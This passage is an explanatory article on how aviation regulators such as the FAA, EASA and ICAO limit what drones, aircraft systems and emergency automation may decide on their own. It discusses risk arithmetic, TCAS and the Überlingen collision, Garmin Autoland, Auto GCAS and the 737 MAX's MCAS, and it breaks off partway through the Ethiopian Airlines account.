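# How regulators limit what aircraft, drones and other machines may decide on their own

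## What counts as an autonomous machine, and why regulators limit it

An autonomy limit is a rule that sets what a machine may decide or do without a person's approval, or without a person able to step in. Aviation regulators set these limits before a machine enters service, and often allow it to do less than it could. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets them in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, often through certification, in which the regulator determines before a design is used that it meets the safety rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the standards on which its member states build their own rules.

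Two delivery drones might fly the same four kilometres from a pharmacy to a hospital roof, and when nothing blocks the route, a passer-by could not tell them apart. The preset drone follows a path its operator drew the evening before, and a person watching on a screen can take over. The self-routing drone uses cameras and software to work out its path in flight, around a new crane or a flock of birds, and nobody can take over.

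EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) distinguishes the two types by how they handle unexpected events. An automatic drone follows a route that the operator set beforehand, and the remote pilot must take control in any event the drone wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone flies safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies.

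That describes what a machine can do, whereas legal definitions tend to depend on whether anyone can intervene. A 2011 circular that makes up most of ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2021) defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight", and EU drone law also depends on whether the remote pilot can intervene. A machine's capability therefore doesn't determine whether it is legally autonomous. A free balloon has no intelligence, yet ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) groups it with autonomous aircraft because nobody can manage its flight in real time. An airliner's automation can hold a course, balance the fuel and in some cases land, but a pilot monitors all of it. Adding a take-over control to the self-routing drone would mean it was no longer autonomous in the legal sense, even with the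 same software. The preset drone would become autonomous in that sense if it had no radio link, although it would gain no new ability.

Even if a machine can fly a route safely by itself, regulators decide separately whether to allow it, and they can shape that permission in several ways.

### The forms a limit can take

Most approvals combine more than one of these:

- The operational domain, meaning the declared conditions of place, weather, traffic and speed in which a system may work. An authority might let the self-routing drone fly over farmland in daylight and nowhere else. ICAO suggests this treatment for remotely piloted aircraft that cannot fit in with other traffic: keep them within the pilot's sight, in airspace reserved for them, or away from heavily populated areas.
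- Control authority: how far, how often and for how long a system may move an aircraft's controls by itself. Software that may nudge a tail surface by one degree, once, is a much smaller risk than software that may go on pushing.
- Approval of particular decisions. On most airliners the collision-avoidance system works out a climb or a descent, and the pilot flies it.
- Override, which covers who must be able to stop or correct the machine, and how quickly. In the 2011 circular ICAO gave this power to the remote pilot "at any time".
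- Change after approval. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, "learned" AI stays fixed once in service, and each new version has to go through safety assurance again. "Learning" AI goes on adapting in operation, so nobody can check each version before it flies. The agency treats that kind as a research topic for now.

One form of limit can partly replace another. ICAO accepted that a state might allow aircraft with no remote pilot, provided that they flew under special provisions or in segregated airspace, where they would meet no ordinary traffic. A narrow operational domain then compensates for the missing override. For the same reason, the two drones could end up with very different permissions. The operator of the self-routing one might get approval to fly it in an empty valley years before getting approval for a city.

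### How aviation counts risk

Whatever form the limit takes, the regulator has to judge how bad a failure would be and how often it might happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the FAA's method for large aeroplanes. Engineers start with the failures they can identify and sort each "failure condition" into one of five classes by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The worse the class, the lower the probability the FAA allows.

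Each component also has an assurance level, which sets how rigorously its makers must develop and check it. The level depends on how bad the component's failure could be. The FAA describes five levels, which engineers label A to E, matched to the five failure classes.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |
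| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

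According to the FAA, the one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. Although the number rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption, the FAA keeps it because aircraft built using it and the accompanying engineering judgment have had an acceptable record.

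As part of that judgment, engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to make the design acceptable.

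Why not simply fly the thing and count? Suppose that failures strike at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a manufacturer needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ at one in a billion, T is three billion hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to log those hours, and they would have to do it without a single such failure. By the same formula, an ordinary test campaign of three thousand faultless hours supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand per hour, which is a million times too high. If engineers change the software halfway through, the earlier hours are, strictly, evidence about a different system.

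Manufacturers therefore estimate the failure rate from the system's design. Bench tests and fleet records can show that a sensor fails about once in 100,000 hours. If two such sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). That is well within the limit, and the estimate doesn't require three thousand years of flying. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A shared design error, a maintenance mistake or a lightning strike can disable both sensors at once, and the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes.

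Software makes this harder because two computers running the same faulty program will go wrong together, and a program does not wear out at a rate that bench tests can measure. For complex systems, the FAA and manufacturers have come to rely on the quality of the development process as well, including whether engineers wrote down what the system must do, traced each part of the design to those requirements, and tested it against them. A component's assurance level determines how much of this work it needs.

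It also varies with the kind of flying. The public expects more of a scheduled airline than of an experimental aircraft or a small drone. The FAA suggests that level D, near the bottom of the scale, may be enough for a small drone's systems even if their failure could cause loss of control. On an airliner, the same function would need level A.

### Pilotless aircraft in international law

International law has restricted pilotless aircraft since before the Second World War. A protocol of 1929, in force from 1933, prohibited pilotless flight over another state's territory without special authorisation. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which still governs international civil aviation, kept that rule as Article 8 and also required each state to ensure that, where civil aircraft fly, a pilotless aircraft is "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

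Article 8 covers both drones flying to the hospital if they cross a border. Remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft both existed by the First World War, so ICAO reads "without a pilot" to mean without a pilot on board. In 2004, its member states endorsed wording that expressly included "programmed and fully autonomous" aircraft. The article lets each state decide whether to allow autonomous aircraft to fly over its territory.

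ICAO later narrowed its planning to remotely piloted aircraft. In September 2009, a study group concluded that only these could fly alongside crewed aircraft in shared airspace and at airports, and it dropped other uncrewed aircraft from its work. ICAO made this position public in a circular of March 2011, writing that only remotely piloted aircraft would join the international system "in the foreseeable future" and that it was not considering fully autonomous operations. It added that pilots might use an autopilot, but technology would under no circumstances replace the pilot's responsibility.

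ICAO based part of its justification on Article 8. It reasoned that the drafters had insisted on control, so a remote pilot was "therefore essential" for any unmanned aircraft flying close to other civil aircraft. This reading of the treaty is debatable, because "so controlled as to obviate danger" describes a result, and a state could hold that good software achieves it. ICAO's practical reason is stronger. Other pilots and air traffic controllers have to be able to predict what an unmanned aircraft will do, and in 2011 the way to ensure that was to have a licensed person who could act on instructions.

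The plan has taken a long time to carry out, even for aircraft with remote pilots. ICAO's standards for operators who fly them internationally apply only from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. In March 2026, ICAO was still finalising its provisions on the command link, the use of airports and avoiding other traffic, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* (2026). ICAO's Legal Committee also confirmed at the end of October 2026 that more work is needed on how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, partly to prevent a patchwork of national rules, according to Thome (2026), in *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*.

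### Whether to hold capable machines back

Some of this caution concerns machines that do not yet work well enough, and hardly anyone objects to that. It is harder to decide whether a regulator should still refuse to let a system act alone after it has performed well in every trial.

One reason to refuse approval for an autonomous drone is that trials cover only the situations somebody thought of. A drone that chooses its own route may have avoided a thousand cranes but never encountered a hospital roof during a fire drill. With an automatic drone, the machine handles what its makers foresaw and the remote pilot handles the rest. An autonomous drone has to handle both, and it is difficult to see what test could establish that it copes with "all kinds" of unforeseen events, as EASA describes it. This reasoning assumes that people improvise better than software does. That is probably right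 in many emergencies, although a person who has watched a reliable machine for hours may be slow to take over.

Verification is a separate worry, and it seems to me the weightiest one can raise from the arithmetic above.

Test flights cannot show a rate of one in a billion, because that would take three billion hours, so regulators rely on engineers who can explain the design. Engineers cannot give that explanation for a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The FAA gives the example of a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement, and warns that it may not even be possible to identify the ways such a system might misbehave.

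The severity of the harm matters too. An airline can learn from a frozen seat-back screen and fix it, but learning about catastrophic failures by letting them happen would cause unacceptable harm. The FAA therefore starts with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would be minor, and moves to higher-risk uses as experience accumulates. Under this approach, the limits should loosen as evidence comes in. It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to riskier uses, since a million hours of small drones flying over fields are only indirect evidence about an airliner in a thunderstorm.

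Someone also has to be responsible for what the machine does. The FAA's view is that an AI system "is not accountable for anything". As automation takes over tasks from the pilot, responsibility moves to the people who designed the system. The agency avoids describing AI in human terms partly because doing so blurs who is responsible. The need for accountability is a good reason to name a responsible party before the machine flies, but a weaker reason to require an override, because a manufacturer can be held responsible even for an aircraft that nobody can stop.

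The main argument against these limits is that people cause accidents too, and a rule that keeps a person in charge leaves room for that person's mistakes. By a British estimate from the 1960s, nine in ten severe accidents had causes outside the aircraft's systems. A hypothetical new automatic function might prevent a third of those accidents but cause a catastrophe once every 100 million flight hours. Over a billion flight hours, at the accident rate of that time, it would prevent about 300 severe accidents and cause 10. It would still miss the target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours by a factor of ten.

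The example is too favorable to the machine. Severe accidents are much rarer today, so there are fewer to prevent. Someone would also have to show that the function fails only once in 100 million hours, which by the same formula takes 300 million hours without a failure. The FAA cautions that its probability figures are tools for judging equipment, not goals for the accident rate. That partly supports the critics of strict limits, because a rule that judges each piece of equipment by its own failures can reject something that would have saved lives overall. ICAO's minimum for unmanned aircraft in shared airspace is closer to the comparison these critics want. It requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

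Limits on autonomy can also prevent regulators from getting the evidence that would justify lifting them. Operators can accumulate large numbers of flight hours only in service, which requires permission. The FAA accepts this argument for lower-risk uses, where it warns that undue burdens raise costs and make it harder to gain experience.

The argument that unmanned aircraft spare pilots from what ICAO calls "dull, dirty or dangerous" work is also common, but it supports autonomy only where the radio link is unreliable or there are too few remote pilots for the work. Otherwise, a remote pilot could fly the aircraft without being in danger.

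The disagreement reached ICAO's Assembly in 2025. The Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO), which represents air traffic control providers, asked for flight rules that would support highly automated operations (*CATS CONOPS and Flight Rules Think Paper anchor ICAO Assembly dialogue*, 2025). The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) answered that there was still "considerable doubt" about how advanced automation and AI would fit into existing systems and procedures. Providers have a stake in cheaper and denser traffic, and controllers have a stake in their own role.

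How well an autonomous machine must perform depends largely on what it would replace. It must meet a high standard to replace an alert, well-trained crew, but when the only pilot of a small aircraft has lost consciousness, it just has to do better than an aircraft with nobody flying it.

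## Emergency systems that may overrule or replace a pilot

In emergencies, regulators most often give a machine final authority when two airliners with healthy crews are on a collision course and the air traffic controller has not noticed.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. Serious research on such devices began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, led Congress to require one. By the end of 1993, every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats flying in United States airspace had to carry the full version, TCAS II.

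Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that already report altitude to ground radar. As the FAA explains in its booklet on the system, the unit uses successive replies to calculate the range *r* and the closing speed *v*, and from those the time left until the closest approach:

τ = r / v

Time is a better trigger than distance because it measures how long the crew has to act. Two aircraft with 35 seconds left before they meet are almost seven nautical miles apart when closing at 710 knots, but only two miles apart at 200 knots. The software also estimates the time until both aircraft reach the same height, and normally issues an alert only when both times are short. Fixed minimum distances cover aircraft that converge so slowly that the estimated time before they meet stays long even when they are close.

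Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the sequence is:

- 48 seconds before closest approach, a voice calls "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre.
- At 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed.
- By 30 seconds, the pilot should have begun the manoeuvre. For a climb or descent, the usual target is 1,500 feet per minute.
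- If that proves too little, a stronger advisory asks for 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilot has two and a half seconds to respond.

Nearer the ground, the warning can be as short as 15 seconds, and below about 1,000 feet there are no resolution advisories at all.

The software chooses a direction by projecting both a climb and a descent and comparing the vertical separation each would give. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where it can, and selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, because if both aircraft climbed they might be no safer. The unit that detects the conflict first picks a direction and sends the other a message every second that rules out the same direction. If both units choose the same direction at the same time, the one whose transponder has the higher address number switches to the other direction.

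The FAA tested TCAS in stages. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers monitored its advisories. In 1987, Piedmont flew another 1,200 hours in which pilots could see the displays and act on them. United and Northwest later added about 4,500 hours. These were too few flight hours to demonstrate a very low failure rate, so engineers also simulated millions of encounters.

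The FAA's safety study found that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. It also found that TCAS would cause some that would not otherwise have happened, a trade-off the agency accepted.

### The Überlingen collision

TCAS could prevent a collision only if pilots followed its instructions, and in 2002 the rules were unclear on what to do when a controller gave the opposite instruction. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was crossing its path near Überlingen in southern Germany, also at 36,000 feet.

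One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, and a third on another frequency, from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from the controller's display and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

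| Time | Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | – |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS advises a climb; the pilot begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | – | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | Copilot points out the advice to climb; captain replies, "He is guiding us down" | – |
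| 21:35:03 | 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | – |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | – | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | – | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb; the aircraft is still descending | – |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was approaching from the left.

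The recorded altitudes suggest that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet in its final descent, so the two would have passed roughly that far apart if the Boeing had stayed level. The gap would have been wider if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the controller had no display showing what TCAS had advised.

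The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. But it found that the crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and it called the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. On that evidence, the captain interpreted a flawed manual reasonably when he decided to descend.

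Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the advisory regardless of a controller's instructions. ICAO now gives the advisory priority, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a reference site for pilots. United States guidance does the same. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not issue a contrary instruction, and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over.

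Engineers also changed the software so that the next version of TCAS can reverse its advice in more of the cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one pilot has not followed it.

### Why a pilot still flies the manoeuvre

In most aircraft, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) cannot move the controls. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the advised climb or descent by hand, and may refuse if the maneuver would endanger the aircraft. The FAA also allows a pilot to disregard an advisory after definitely sighting the other aircraft, but the crew is then responsible for staying clear of it.

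One reason to keep the pilot involved is that TCAS works from incomplete information. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and its advice may conflict with the path an aircraft needs to follow to clear high ground, which the pilot may know about. But pilots have only five seconds to respond, which leaves little time to check the advice, and they can also make mistakes. Some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" did the opposite of what the advisory required, often enough that engineers changed the words to "level off, level off".

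Airbus has automated this step on some aircraft, beginning with the A380 in 2009. The autopilot flies the manoeuvre, and the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. This removes the delay and the chance of a pilot turning the wrong way, but the pilots must notice if the manoeuvre is wrong.

### Computing the advice in advance

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules with many special cases, and accidents such as Überlingen exposed gaps in it. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, instead described how aircraft tend to move, how pilots tend to respond and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then worked out the best advice for each situation before any aircraft flew with it.

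The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. A situation *s* includes the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally and the advisory already in force. The expected cost of giving advisory *a* in situation *s* is:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

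*C* is the immediate cost, such as the disturbance an alert causes. *P* is the probability of moving to the next situation *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory available in each. The computer starts at the closest approach, where it is clear whether the aircraft are dangerously close, and works backwards in small time steps.

For illustration, suppose that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If the risk of a near-collision is 0.2 percent without an alert and 0.01 percent with one, the expected penalty is 2 points for staying silent and 5.1 for alerting, so the unit stays silent. If the risks are 3 percent and 0.1 percent, the expected penalties are 30 and 6, so the unit issues an advisory to the crew. The real penalties differ, and engineers adjusted them over many rounds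 of simulation to keep collisions rare without constant false alarms.

The aircraft carries the results in a table. Because its sensors are imprecise, the unit estimates which situations it might be in during flight and gives each a weight. It then looks up the penalty for every advisory in those situations and picks the advisory with the lowest weighted average. The unit also applies some rules in flight, including those for coordinating with the other aircraft.

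A fixed table is easier to approve than a system that works out a new solution each time. Testers can run the finished table through millions of encounters and know that every aircraft will carry the same one. Looking up an entry also takes a predictable amount of time. A manufacturer whose system optimised in flight would also have to show that it always finished in time and reached a sound answer in situations nobody had tested.

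The table has too many entries for a person to read, and it is optimal only for the model used to compute it. If real pilots respond more slowly than those in the model, the table can give poor advice even when it has been computed correctly. Engineers can at least examine that assumption because they wrote the model and set the penalties themselves, which they don't do for a neural network trained on examples.

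### Automatic emergency landing

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over far more of the flight. Its inspiration was a Learjet that flew on for hours in October 1999 after its pilots stopped responding, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Garmin first won certification for the system in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, with one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). Autoland began on small aircraft that one pilot can fly. The first twin-engine jet to have it was the HondaJet Elite II, in February 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026).

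The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. In the third case, a separate function brings the aircraft down to breathable air, and the system then makes the same check. If nobody responds to a check, Autoland takes over. The check can be as simple as the question "Are you alert?" on the cockpit displays, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Hands off*.

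Autoland then chooses an airport and a runway based on runway length and surface, crosswind, fuel, terrain and weather. It can route around thunderstorms and switch destinations if conditions change. It broadcasts its intentions by radio, lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The screens show passengers how to talk to air traffic control, and later how to open the door.

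A pilot can cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. If someone disconnects it, a message explains how to turn it back on, in case a frightened passenger pressed the wrong button.

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, but their systems need duplicate or triplicate equipment and special radio guidance at the airport. Garmin thought these requirements would keep its Autoland system out of most small aircraft. Its aviation head, Phil Straub, told The Air Current in January 2026 that Autoland was for a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the flight would probably end badly without it. The FAA and EASA generally accepted this argument and certified Autoland to lower reliability standards. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would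 say which requirements had been relaxed.

Garmin had performed some 800 automatic landings by early 2020, according to AOPA. Even if every one was faultless, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails in no more than about one landing in 270. A failure rate that high would be unacceptable for an airline, but very good for passengers who can't fly the aircraft themselves.

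### The first real use, with two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and Autoland engaged and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. During the flight, the system broadcast an automated radio message reporting "pilot incapacitation". *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that the FAA's early statement mentioned lost communication and an Autoland activation. Together, the broadcast and the statement could easily give the impression that the pilots had passed out.

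Buffalo River Aviation, the operator of a King Air B200 that lost cabin pressure, said that both pilots put on oxygen masks immediately, that the emergency systems engaged automatically, and that the crew chose to leave them on (quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). The company gave cloud, icing, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss as the reasons for that choice. It added that the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

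An operator has an interest in defending its crew, and the pilots had not spoken publicly by January 2026. But a corporate pilot flying nearby told AIN of hearing someone, apparently through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressurisation, which is independent evidence that at least one of them was conscious. It is less clear why Autoland started, since the FAA describes a check for pilot response after the emergency descent. The crew may have missed the prompt or chosen not to respond.

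Pilots have disagreed about whether the crew made the right choice. The weather and terrain support their decision, as does the fact that people short of oxygen often don't notice their judgment failing. But the FAA-approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. It also gave little information to a pilot monitoring the system. The Air Current reported that the manual did not mention that Autoland cannot break off a bad landing and try again, and that the pilots found they could not change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland. The FAA said it was investigating and that partially incapacitated pilots may use the system.

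The crew's decision seems defensible, since they could take back control, but it raises a harder problem for the regulator. The regulator had accepted lower reliability because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody flying it, whereas in Colorado the alternative was two trained pilots in oxygen masks. If crews come to use Autoland whenever something goes wrong, the argument for accepting lower reliability weakens. Critics faulted some pilots of Cirrus light aircraft for using the whole-aircraft parachute when they might have landed by hand, but its use has become normal, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. Crews may well come to treat Autoland the same way, and regulators would then have reason to ask for higher reliability and for training in how to supervise it.

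### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

A fighter pilot close to the ground may have far less time than the King Air's crew. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed by the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, takes control of the aircraft without asking. The Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014. Approval came from the military, not from the FAA, and the engineers worked to three requirements in strict order:

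1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid the collision.

Preventing a crash into the ground is the system's last priority because fighter pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The computer therefore continually projects an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only at the last moment, typically a second or two before there would be too little room to escape. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can still override the recovery.

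Under this ranking, the system should not intervene when its navigation data may be unreliable, so some aircraft it might have saved will crash.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived towards the ground while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. A few might have recovered unaided, but the flight data show they had little time left, so this record is much stronger evidence than Autoland's single landing.

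### What earned these systems their authority

Each of these systems has a narrow task, so developers can simulate most of the situations it will meet. The time available to react explains much of the difference in control authority. TCAS can allow a pilot five seconds to react, whereas Auto GCAS acts so late that waiting for the pilot would defeat its purpose. Autoland is an exception because it may fly for many minutes. It was given authority because the expected alternative was much worse, and that depends on who can still fly the aircraft.

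All of these systems also give a capable pilot some way to refuse or cancel their actions. This protects against a system that acts wrongly, but only if the pilot recognises what it is doing and has time to respond. Boeing assumed both too readily when it designed the 737 MAX's flight control software.

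## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits placed on its flight control software

Boeing added flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to change how the 737 MAX felt to pilots during manoeuvres that an airliner should rarely make, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. They also cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020).

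### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing's early tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Because a wing stalls if that angle gets too large, the handling rules described in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) require the control column to become harder to pull as the angle rises.

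MCAS supplied the missing resistance by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser themselves with thumb switches to relieve the force on the column, which is called trimming. The software worked only in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, and above a threshold angle that the aircraft should never reach in normal service. It also had a commercial purpose, because pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training if the two handled alike.

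The MAX has a vane on each side that measures the angle of attack and feeds a flight control computer. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using only the vane on its own side, and the software did not compare the two readings.

### How its authority grew

In Boeing's 2012 design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees of its 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more help near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speed, tapering to 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full low-speed activation lasted around nine seconds.

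MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, but its design did not cap the total across activations. The system reset when a pilot used the trim switches, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabiliser again from its new position. Two full activations without enough correction in between could push the stabiliser to its full nose-down position.

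Boeing told investigators that it had re-evaluated the larger stabiliser movement and found the hazard no worse, but Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's simulator tests had never let a false activation run to the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the increase but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it.

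### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Bali replaced the aircraft's left vane. The new one read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew eventually cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely, but the captain's written report did not mention that step or the stall warning that had run throughout the flight.

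The aircraft took off again the next morning with 189 people on board. The table shows data from the flight recorder. On the trim scale, a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

| Local time | Event | Trim setting |
|---|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | The captain's column starts to shake, warning falsely of a stall | – |
| 06:22:33 | Flaps fully retracted; automatic trim pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds | 6.1 to 3.8 |
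| 06:22:44 | The crew trims nose-up for 5 seconds and extends the flaps; the aircraft loses about 600 feet | Up to 4.7 |
| 06:25:27 | Flaps fully retracted again; MCAS resumes | About 6 |
| 06:25:27 to 06:30:48 | MCAS activates 21 times; the crew trims nose-up after each one | Mostly 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 06:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over | About 5.4 |
| 06:31:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 8 seconds; the first officer trims back for 1 | 3.5 |
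| 06:31:15 | MCAS trims for 3 seconds; the first officer trims back for 5 in all, pulling with 65 pounds of force | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS trims for 8 seconds; the first officer trims back for 2, pulling with 82 pounds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS trims for 4 seconds; the first officer pulls with 93 pounds and the descent passes 10,000 feet per minute | 0.3 |
| 06:31:54 | The flight data recording ends | – |

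The crew unknowingly switched MCAS off for about two minutes by extending the flaps. They then retracted the flaps, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of why.

For the next five minutes, the captain kept the aircraft roughly level by trimming nose-up after each MCAS activation, while the first officer looked for and then read a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not cover the stabiliser. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming was needed. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds. FAA rules allow a design to require no more than 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands.

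### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure but left the software unchanged. The procedure described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and leave it disconnected.

The Ethiopian crew had that procedure. Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right one's. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations issued in September 2019 by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After another activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS, but it left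 the stabiliser pushing the nose down and disabled the pilots' thumb switches.

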